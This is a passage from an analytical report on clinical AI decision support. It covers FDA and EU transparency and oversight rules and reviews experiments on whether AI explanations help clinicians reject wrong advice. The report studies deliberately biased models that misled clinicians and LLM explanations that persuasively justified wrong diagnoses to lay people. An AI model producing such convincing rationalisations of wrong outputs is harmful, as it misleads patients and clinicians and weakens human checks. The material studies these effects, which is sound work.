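It is less clear how a complex machine-learning model could meet the fourth criterion. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarize, but it doesn't directly explain how AI products can meet the criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out this gap but slightly overstates it by calling the guidance silent on AI. The FDA's three worked examples of software that meets the fourth criterion rest on practice guidelines, published studies and a comparison with similar patients. The mammogram program, which learned from a large set of cases, fails for lack of disclosure, not because of its method.

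The disclosure list describes how software can avoid regulation as a device. The guidance doesn't cover what makers of regulated devices must tell clinicians, so a hospital that buys an FDA-cleared image reader can't assume it will receive the same information. The hospital can still use the list to question the vendor, and refuse to buy if the answers are poor.

### Whether urgency and automation bias still count

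The 2022 guidance dealt with time-critical decisions and automation bias under the third criterion. After the FDA revised it in January 2026, law firms disagreed about what had happened to these two factors. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA had removed them, so that more kinds of software could avoid device status. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reported that the FDA had moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, and Gonzalez and Newberger agreed. Covington found that time-critical decisions had moved there too and that the agency's overall approach was unchanged.

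The text supports the second reading. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA now states that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. In the same part of the guidance, the FDA defines automation bias and says it considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether independent review is possible. Gonzalez and Newberger quote the sentence on automation and urgency from the January 6 version, so the FDA didn't add it later. Software must meet all four criteria, so failing the fourth is enough to make it a device, even though the discussion disappeared from the third, as Sheppard Mullin correctly notes.

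The National Law Review noted that at least one passage in the January 6 version still treated urgent software as failing the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The FDA's note on the January 29 version describes a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update. The examples still show traces of the old approach, because the FDA says there that several urgent functions fail "Criterion 3 or 4". One of these functions is software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record and raises an alarm, the kind of alert Adam Hart received in Nevada. Under this guidance, no amount of disclosure would exempt such software from device regulation.

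Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice, since urgent software was already a device. But it does limit one new concession. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave a single specific answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency still says such software fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. If urgency counted only under the third criterion, an urgent tool with one answer might have qualified for this concession. It can't qualify now, because urgency counts under the fourth criterion.

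Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the agency cites only one paper, from 2004, in support. One paper is weak support for such a broad rule, but later experiments, including those with Lyell's students and Dratsch's radiologists, found that wrong advice can mislead people with medical training. These two experiments don't settle whether urgency makes this worse.

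### The same risk score over two time spans

The FDA's guidance gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The program meets the first criterion because these are separate measurements rather than a continuous signal, and it meets the second because they are ordinary medical information. It fails the third because it gives one specific answer, but the FDA uses it to illustrate the new concession, which applies only if the developer also meets the fourth criterion. The doctor must therefore be able to see the inputs, the method and how well the score has performed in similar patients.

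If the same program predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device, even though the inputs are the same and the developer could disclose just as much. The FDA doesn't say which criterion this version fails, but it is most likely the fourth, because a doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act rather than study a validation report.

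Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA doesn't say where the line falls between these two cases. Other examples narrow the gap a little. The FDA extends its concession to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It considers software time-critical when the software predicts hospitalization for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, but the agency gives no time span for the prediction. A developer whose program predicts risk over the next week would have to guess whether the FDA would consider it time-critical.

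The period a prediction covers is only a rough guide to how long a clinician has to check it. A family doctor might see a ten-year risk score with four minutes of the appointment left, while a hospital team might have an hour to discuss a 24-hour score. A safety lead therefore needs to find out how much time clinicians will have to check each recommendation, whatever the software's legal status.

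### Understanding the system or trusting its record

The FDA's list combines two ideas about what entitles a clinician to rely on a recommendation. One is that she understands how the system reached it, and the other is that the system has a validated record of being right. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about which matters more.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. A hospital that prefers a less accurate system because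 doctors can understand it may harm patients. London would limit each system to the task for which testing has shown it to be accurate.

Durán and Jongsma developed a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). On their account, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: formal verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also doubt that explanations can remove the need for further justification, because if a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program too. They add that a justified belief does not settle what to do. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a tumor is malignant and still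 have to decide with the patient whether to operate.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue on technical grounds that clinicians should not use explanations such as heat maps to justify a decision about one patient. A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected a system's output. If it highlights part of a lung on an X-ray that the system labels as pneumonia, it shows where the system drew its evidence but not whether the system responded to a real sign of infection or to something irrelevant in the same place. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead, though they think that such methods can help developers look for faults across many cases.

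A well-known case counts against relying on a system's track record alone. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of them learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true of the hospital data, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home could have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. More testing on data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients survived more often in that data too. The researchers found the problem because one model had rules they could read.

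The validation test covered the wrong task. Predicting who dies under normal care is different from predicting who can safely go without it, and a trial of the second task could have revealed the danger. But somebody has to notice that the tasks differ, and these researchers noticed because they could read the model. The example is a strong reason for developers and hospital evaluators to understand a model before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to expect each clinician to work through the model at the bedside.

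In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard offered a different reply to the case for accuracy. They argued that a system benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, so doctors may achieve more with a less accurate system they understand than with a more accurate one they misread or ignore. Whether they do has to be tested experimentally, and the evidence on explanations is mixed.

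Validation also has weaknesses. It took outside researchers to expose the failings of the Epic Sepsis Model, and peer reviewers had missed the leaked data that Tang and colleagues found. A validation record deserves much more weight if someone other than the developer produced it, using data from patients like those the clinician treats.

A system's overall accuracy can also hide poor performance for some groups of patients. Suppose a system is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have had heart surgery. It is right for 70 of those 100 and for 880 of the other 900. A doctor who knows only that the system is 95 percent accurate overall will trust it too much for patients who have had heart surgery, for whom it is wrong three times in ten. She needs accuracy figures for separate groups of patients, which the developer can supply without explaining how the model works.

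### Information about the system and about one output

The dispute is easier to resolve when a hospital asks separately whether clinicians should use the system for a given group of patients and whether there is reason to doubt its recommendation for a particular patient.

Information about the system answers the first question. It covers the intended use, training data, validation results and known failures, and it stays the same for every patient until the developer changes the system. Theunissen and Browning, in *Putting Explainable AI in Context* (2022), call for "institutional explanations" of this sort, which give a clinician reasons to rely on a system in her own setting. The developer and the hospital have to provide these reasons, because the clinician can't work them out from a score on a screen.

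To answer the second question, a clinician needs information about the individual output. This can be an explanation of why the system reached it, or a notice that a laboratory value is missing or that the patient is younger than anyone in the training data. Such a notice gives the clinician a reason to doubt the output without describing the system's reasoning. The FDA asks that software identify missing and unexpected values. It says clinicians also benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline.

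London's and Durán and Jongsma's arguments are most persuasive on the first question. A hospital choosing a system should give more weight to good validation than to an appealing account of how it works. But a clinician can't tell from a system's good record which patient is the exception. She needs evidence about the patient, such as the dialysis catheter that Hart saw, and enough knowledge of the system to realize that it may not have taken that evidence into account. A list of the system's inputs can therefore be more useful to her than a heat map, because if kidney function isn't on the list, she knows to check it herself.

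### What European law will require

The duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it regulates as high-risk, whereas the FDA's list applies to software that is exempt from regulation. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and the input data it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for particular groups. The article doesn't plainly require an explanation of every output. It asks developers to describe any technical means the system has of providing one, where this applies. (Patients' right to an explanation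 comes from a different article.)

Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for a real check, including the freedom to disagree that the nurse at UC Davis believed she lacked. It will be difficult to show that these conditions exist in practice, since staff who expect trouble for overriding the system lack real authority even if it has an override button.

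These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The EU delayed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need approval under EU product law, including medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that wants this information has to rely on medical device law or ask for it in its contracts.

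### What the FDA is asking about generative AI

Disclosure is harder for generative AI, which produces new text or images on request. A doctor can type anything into an LLM, so its developer can't list every possible input, and a validation study can cover only a sample of what doctors might ask. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such systems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy, and invited comments until October 19.

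The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A function may give information, direct someone toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that oversight falls as independence rises, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The FDA wants to judge a function by its substance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

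Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge reliability. It raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in place of specialists, and links the user's knowledge to the fourth criterion. This extension is sensible, since very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment coped with wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. The same disclosure can therefore be enough for one doctor to review a recommendation but not for another.

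An LLM may begin with general information and become more directive as a conversation goes on, so a doctor who read the system's limits at the start may not notice when it exceeds them. The FDA therefore proposes to assess realistic conversations and test whether a system stays within its intended scope. It would also test for automation bias and count false confidence on contested medical questions as a safety failure. For agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, the proposed tests include whether a person can step in before an irreversible action. The FDA also asks whether agents need further safeguards because people have less opportunity to review what they do.

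Perhaps the most consequential proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a system goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Monitoring could include repeated tests and regular clinician reviews of a sample of outputs, and the FDA asks how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide the work. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services and has lobbied for this exchange, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a system that will change. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. If it makes this one, the first clinicians to use a system will need to know that they have a shorter record to rely on.

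Many of these products run on an LLM that another company built and can update. The FDA asks how device makers should detect updates, since validation results for an old version may not hold for the new one. It also suggests that LLM developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and that device makers could then cite these files in their applications. Innolitics reports that the FDA would like the files to include known failures in health care and test results for different groups of patients. The files would be confidential, so clinicians would learn of those failures only if the device maker discovered and disclosed them.

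## Choosing whether and how the system explains itself

Many developers add an explanation of why the system gave a particular recommendation for a particular patient, hoping that clinicians who see bad reasons will reject it. Three experiments published between 2023 and 2026 tested this by giving people wrong recommendations in different formats. None clearly showed that explanations helped people reject wrong advice, and written explanations seem to have made lay people less likely to do so.

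### What each format could reveal

| What the system shows | Error it could reveal | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a confidence score | A borderline case | A mistake with a high score |
| Heat map | Use of an irrelevant part of the image | A misreading of the relevant part |
| Similar past cases | A poor match with this patient | Look-alike cases with a different diagnosis |
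| List of possible diagnoses | A likely alternative to the first answer | A right diagnosis that isn't on the list |
| Step-by-step written reasons | A false finding or a bad inference | True findings that don't settle the diagnosis |

A confidence score can show a doctor which cases deserve a second look, though it explains little because it gives no reasons. If a system labels one mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 55 percent confidence and another with 97 percent, she knows to be more careful with the first. This helps only if the system is right about 55 percent of the time when it gives that score, and she can't find that out from one patient.

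A heat map that colors the spine on an X-ray labeled as pneumonia is a warning sign. But even if it colors the lungs, the system may have misread them, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued.

In the third format, software finds the old images that most resemble the new one. Their usefulness depends on which images the software is allowed to show. In the skin experiment described below, it showed only images with the diagnosis the system had predicted. When the system mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, people saw three melanomas beside it and none of the harmless moles that might have looked just as similar.

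Doctors list possible diagnoses partly to avoid settling on one too early. An AI system's list can have the opposite effect if it omits the right diagnosis and the doctor assumes it is complete. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial with 22 doctors at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, half of whom saw an AI system's 10 suggestions for each of 16 written cases. In eight cases, the right diagnosis wasn't among the 10. The researchers probably chose the cases to get this even split, so it doesn't show how often such lists fail.

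Written reasons may not be the reasons behind a recommendation, even though they seem the easiest to check because a doctor can look for each finding in the image. In the skin experiment, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave that diagnosis to an LLM and asked for the reasons. They told the LLM to list only reasons it was certain of and to say nothing else. It could therefore only give reasons supporting the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

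### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps on the kind of error they are best suited to reveal. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), they gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts the number of clinicians at 457, while AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts it at 572, possibly because the higher figure includes people who enrolled but didn't finish.

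Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a model's ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the age-biased model, these highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

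| Ratings shown | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any model, the clinicians were right in 73 percent of cases. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps raised it by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger study might show that the improvement is real, but an improvement of this size would reverse only about a fifth of the drop.

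Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone must know that the colors mark what the model used, realize that it should have used the lungs, and conclude that the rating is worthless. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics such as age. Some may have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that they couldn't see themselves. The experiment shows that heat maps do little to protect clinicians who get no further preparation, but it does not show whether training would help.

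### The same formats for lay people and doctors

Reading a plain English explanation takes no special skill, unlike reading a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations from an LLM with heat maps, similar images and a prediction with only a confidence score. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the earlier preprint contains the detailed results.

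The researchers taught 623 lay people the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border or uneven color. They then showed each person 12 photographs of moles and asked whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Each person saw the AI's output in one of the four formats and judged each image twice, once with the output and once without it.

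Overall, the AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

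The LLM's explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong advice by a significant 11.3 points. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain or the loss than for the conclusion that written explanations make lay people follow AI more.

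Even poor explanations could persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained more from the LLM's text than from heat maps or sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether they were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

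An explanation can mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. In one example, the AI had labeled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The LLM justified this with the warning signs that participants had just learned, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Harmless moles can be lopsided too, so checking the shape against the photograph would not have exposed the mistake. According to Xu and colleagues, the LLM rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. To catch the mistake, a person needs to know how often harmless moles have the same features, which a short tutorial doesn't teach.

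### How accurate the AI must be for an explanation to help

In this experiment the AI was right on 83 percent of images, so the gains outweighed the losses. With a less accurate AI, they might not. If *p* is the share of images on which the AI is right, the average change for lay people who see the LLM's explanations is:

change = 13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or 0.61. Below that accuracy, people would do better without AI. (The rounded figures of 13 and 21 that Xu gives in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* yield 0.62.)

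The same calculation for the bare prediction gives a similar threshold, 63 percent. Adding a written explanation increases both the gain and the loss, so it hardly changes the threshold. A developer who has already decided to show a prediction needs to compare the prediction with and without an explanation. The explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and takes away 6.5 when it is wrong, so it breaks even when the AI is right 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or 58 percent, of the time. By this measure, the explanation was worth showing in the experiment.

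The calculation assumes that people's responses to right and wrong advice wouldn't change if the AI were wrong more often. They probably would, since people who notice many errors may become more skeptical. The calculation also assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad. That is clearly false for skin cancer, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment.

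The second assumption matters here because the AI raised people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but barely changed their accuracy on melanomas. Suppose the correct answers people gain with the AI are mostly avoided false alarms, the ones they lose are mostly missed cancers, and each loss does three times as much harm as each gain does good. The break-even accuracy compared with having no AI is then 63.3 ÷ (13.4 + 63.3), or 83 percent. This is almost exactly the accuracy of the AI in the experiment, so the average improvement of 7.7 points would bring almost no net benefit.

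### Why the doctors seemed hard to mislead

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of skin disease, without a list of options. The AI was right on about 79 percent of the images. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any of the four formats. The researchers conclude that experienced doctors check an explanation against what they know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

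That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when a physician would otherwise have been right, and without AI, the physicians' first choice was right on only 11.5 percent of images. Each physician saw wrong advice on two or three images. Even if all 153 had answered alone first, wrong advice could have overturned only about 44 right answers, spread over four formats. Only about half of them did answer first, so the true number is probably closer to 20.

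The physicians also often did not follow the AI's good advice. With its help, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers for about 60 percent of images, well below the AI's own accuracy. They may therefore have seemed to resist its errors partly because they were reluctant to change their minds, like the dermatologists who kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

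The comparison with medical students avoids one difficulty because both groups did the same task. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students. Greater knowledge of skin disease had a similar effect. However, this definition also covers someone who ignores the AI and gets the hard images wrong, so the result may partly reflect the physicians' greater skill rather than more careful use of the AI.

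The physicians gained most from the prediction alone, which raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 for heat maps, 21.0 for similar images and 17.7 for the LLM's explanations. These differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that explanations hurt accuracy, but they give no reason to expect that adding written explanations will improve it.

Written explanations may help doctors in a different way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they are right. In an online test, the physicians' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy without AI (0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.49 with the LLM's explanations. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient or order a biopsy, even if her first diagnosis is no better. This benefit would need confirming with real referrals.

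### What happened when people saw the AI first

About half of the participants in each group judged the image alone and then saw the AI's output. The others saw the output from the start. The researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

The researchers' own figures are less clear. By the second judgment, both lay people and physicians were about as accurate in one order as in the other. The share of deferential lay people was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw the LLM's explanations. With 153 physicians split among eight groups, that is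 three or four people. Seeing a persuasive explanation first may well lead doctors to defer, but the case for making them answer first depends on trials designed to test the order.

### Whether step-by-step reasons help radiologists catch errors

The most favorable evidence for written explanations comes from radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years in medicine. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans for each case. They typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

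The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three types of output from the LLM GPT-4. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third was a step-by-step account of how the LLM arrived at one diagnosis. The researchers left all of the LLM's mistakes in the outputs.

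| Output | LLM's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was right or wrong. For the list, following advice means giving the first diagnosis on it.)

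Step-by-step reasons produced by far the largest gain, and the only statistically significant one. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors "identify and correct potential errors". Three results in the paper count against that interpretation.

First, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons also got better advice. Asking an LLM to reason in steps often improves its answers, and here the LLM was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed right advice about nine times in 10, so if they would otherwise have got that extra case wrong, it alone would raise their accuracy by about 4.5 points. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, so better advice could account for more than half of the difference.

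Second, these radiologists did not reject wrong advice more often. They followed it in 30.4 percent of cases, while those given a single diagnosis followed it in 25.0 or 30.6 percent, depending on whether the short justification was right. If the steps had helped radiologists spot errors, the 30.4 percent figure should have been clearly lower. When the LLM's diagnosis was right but its steps were wrong, they still followed the diagnosis 94 percent of the time. Perhaps they already knew the answer, but there is little sign that they were judging the diagnosis by its reasons.

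Third, the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using only cases in which the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists appear to have scored 94 percent with step-by-step reasons, 96 percent with the list and 90 percent with a single diagnosis. The researchers point out that this restriction excludes the cases in which the LLM's help made the most difference. The high scores also suggest that the LLM was right in most of the remaining cases, so the comparison is a poor test of whether explanations help people catch errors. However, it does weaken the claim that the format was responsible for the gain.

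When the researchers kept all 20 cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis. The format itself may therefore help. The radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice about as often as the others, so the benefit may have come from accepting right advice more readily. They may also have been better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, which the figures for following advice don't show. With only 23 radiologists in the group, some of the difference could be luck.

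The evidence against the list is stronger. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63 to 80 percent of the time, at least twice the rate when the system offered a single wrong diagnosis. This first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right one was second on the list. The third, fourth and fifth entries never included a right diagnosis that wasn't already in the first two, so they only gave radiologists more to read. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why so many chose the first entry when the second was right.

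The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have discovered any of this by asking them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Greater confidence and trust may help to sell a product, but they don't necessarily make doctors better at rejecting wrong advice.

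### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Studies by Jabbour, Xu and Spitzer differ on whether explanations help, but they disagree much less when right and wrong advice are considered separately. In Jabbour's study, heat maps made little difference to how well clinicians coped with a biased model. In Xu's, an LLM's text made lay people follow more wrong advice. In Spitzer's, radiologists followed about as much wrong advice with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis. The radiologists' overall gain from explanations is consistent with this, because most of the advice they received was right.

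Expertise explains some of the remaining differences. The radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about 70 percent of the time even when the LLM gave little or no reason, presumably because they could read the scans. A lay person looking at a mole has little knowledge to check the AI's opinion against. But expertise is a less reliable defense than Xu's results suggest. The biased model misled Jabbour's clinicians even though the task was close to their daily work and they were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Their unaided accuracy was much higher than that of Xu's primary care physicians, so they had more right answers that bad advice could change to wrong ones. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

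The source of the explanation also matters. A heat map of a model that uses age to diagnose pneumonia contains evidence against the model's rating, but a clinician has to recognize it. In Xu's experiment, the LLM was given a label and argued for it, so the text itself contained no warning for lay people. In Spitzer's experiment, the LLM worked toward its own diagnosis, so its mistakes could at least appear in the steps. But Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

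Both LLM experiments used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. A more accurate model gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, so an explanation that increases reliance will do more good on average. But the model may also explain its remaining mistakes more convincingly. Neither experiment can show which effect is larger with current models.

None of the experiments tested an explanation that gave the evidence against a recommendation as well as the evidence for it. Xu and colleagues propose something close to this for clinicians, but it has not been tested. The system would give a brief reason in routine cases, and show similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from its own. The proposal makes sense because clinicians most need something to check when they and the system disagree.

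### When to leave an explanation out

Developers should leave out an explanation if the people who will see it can't check it against independent evidence, or if a test that includes wrong recommendations shows that it does more harm than good. People who can't check an explanation can respond only to how convincing it sounds, and in Xu's experiment this led lay people to follow right and wrong advice alike. Fluent explanations for patients therefore need particular care. For clinicians, a bare prediction with a well-tested confidence score is a sensible starting point, and developers should have to show that anything added helps.

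A test of an explanation should compare how clinicians perform with the prediction alone and with the prediction plus the explanation, using clinicians from the same specialty and the same deliberately inserted errors. Suppose a system is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. With the explanation, clinicians reach the right diagnosis in 18 more of those 900 cases, but they also accept the system's wrong answer in 10 more of the other 100. If the 18 are patients spared a follow-up scan and the 10 are patients whose cancer is missed, the hospital should leave the explanation out, even though it adds a net eight correct diagnoses.

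This rule applies to heat maps and written arguments for a recommendation, not to the facts a clinician needs to check the recommendation herself. A developer can leave out a persuasive argument but should still show the data and sources behind the output, along with its known limits.

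## Choosing whether the clinician or the system answers first

A hospital must decide when clinicians see a system's output, as well as what the system shows. If a clinician sees the output from the start, it may influence how she interprets the case. If she has to answer first, she may stick to a wrong answer even when the system gives the right one. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians answer first, but experiments comparing the two orders among medical professionals don't all favor answering first.

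### Three procedures and the errors they miss

| Procedure | Steps | Cost in time | Errors it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| System first | The clinician opens the case with the output on the screen and gives one answer | No extra step | Wrong outputs that she would have avoided alone |
| Clinician first | She records an answer, sees the output, and keeps or changes her answer | A second look at every case | Her own mistakes, if she won't give them up |
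| Alert on disagreement | She records an answer, and the software shows its output only if it differs | A second look at disputed cases | Mistakes that she and the system share, and her own if she won't give them up |

Suppose a radiologist and a system each sort 1,000 scans into normal and abnormal. Both are right on 850, only the radiologist is right on 50, only the system is right on 70, and both are wrong on 30. If the software alerts her only when they disagree, she takes a second look at 120 scans instead of 1,000. She gets no alert for the 30 shared errors, but showing her every output would not help with those, because she would see only matching answers. For a yes-or-no question, the absence of an alert gives her the same information as a matching answer, so alerting only on disagreement saves time with little downside. For an open question, such as the cause of a fever, two answers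 can partly overlap, so it is harder to decide what counts as a disagreement.

Large screening programs have adopted different procedures. In an American trial that plans to include 400,000 participants, radiologists in the AI group see a one-page AI report before any other image when they open a mammogram, according to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*.

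Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real world implementation of AI*, followed breast screening at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. According to *PRAIM Studie*, the radiologist first read the mammogram without further AI support. If she called it unsuspicious and the system had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. This "safety net" could catch a missed cancer, but it gave no alert when a radiologist was suspicious of a healthy breast.

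The same software also labeled some mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so for those women the system answered first. AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings* reports that radiologists spent less time on these mammograms than on the rest. Spending less time may be sensible if the label is nearly always right, but it makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer that the system missed. The study can't show how much the safety net achieved by itself, because the software combined it with the labels and radiologists chose when to use the software.

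### The "From tool to teammate" trial

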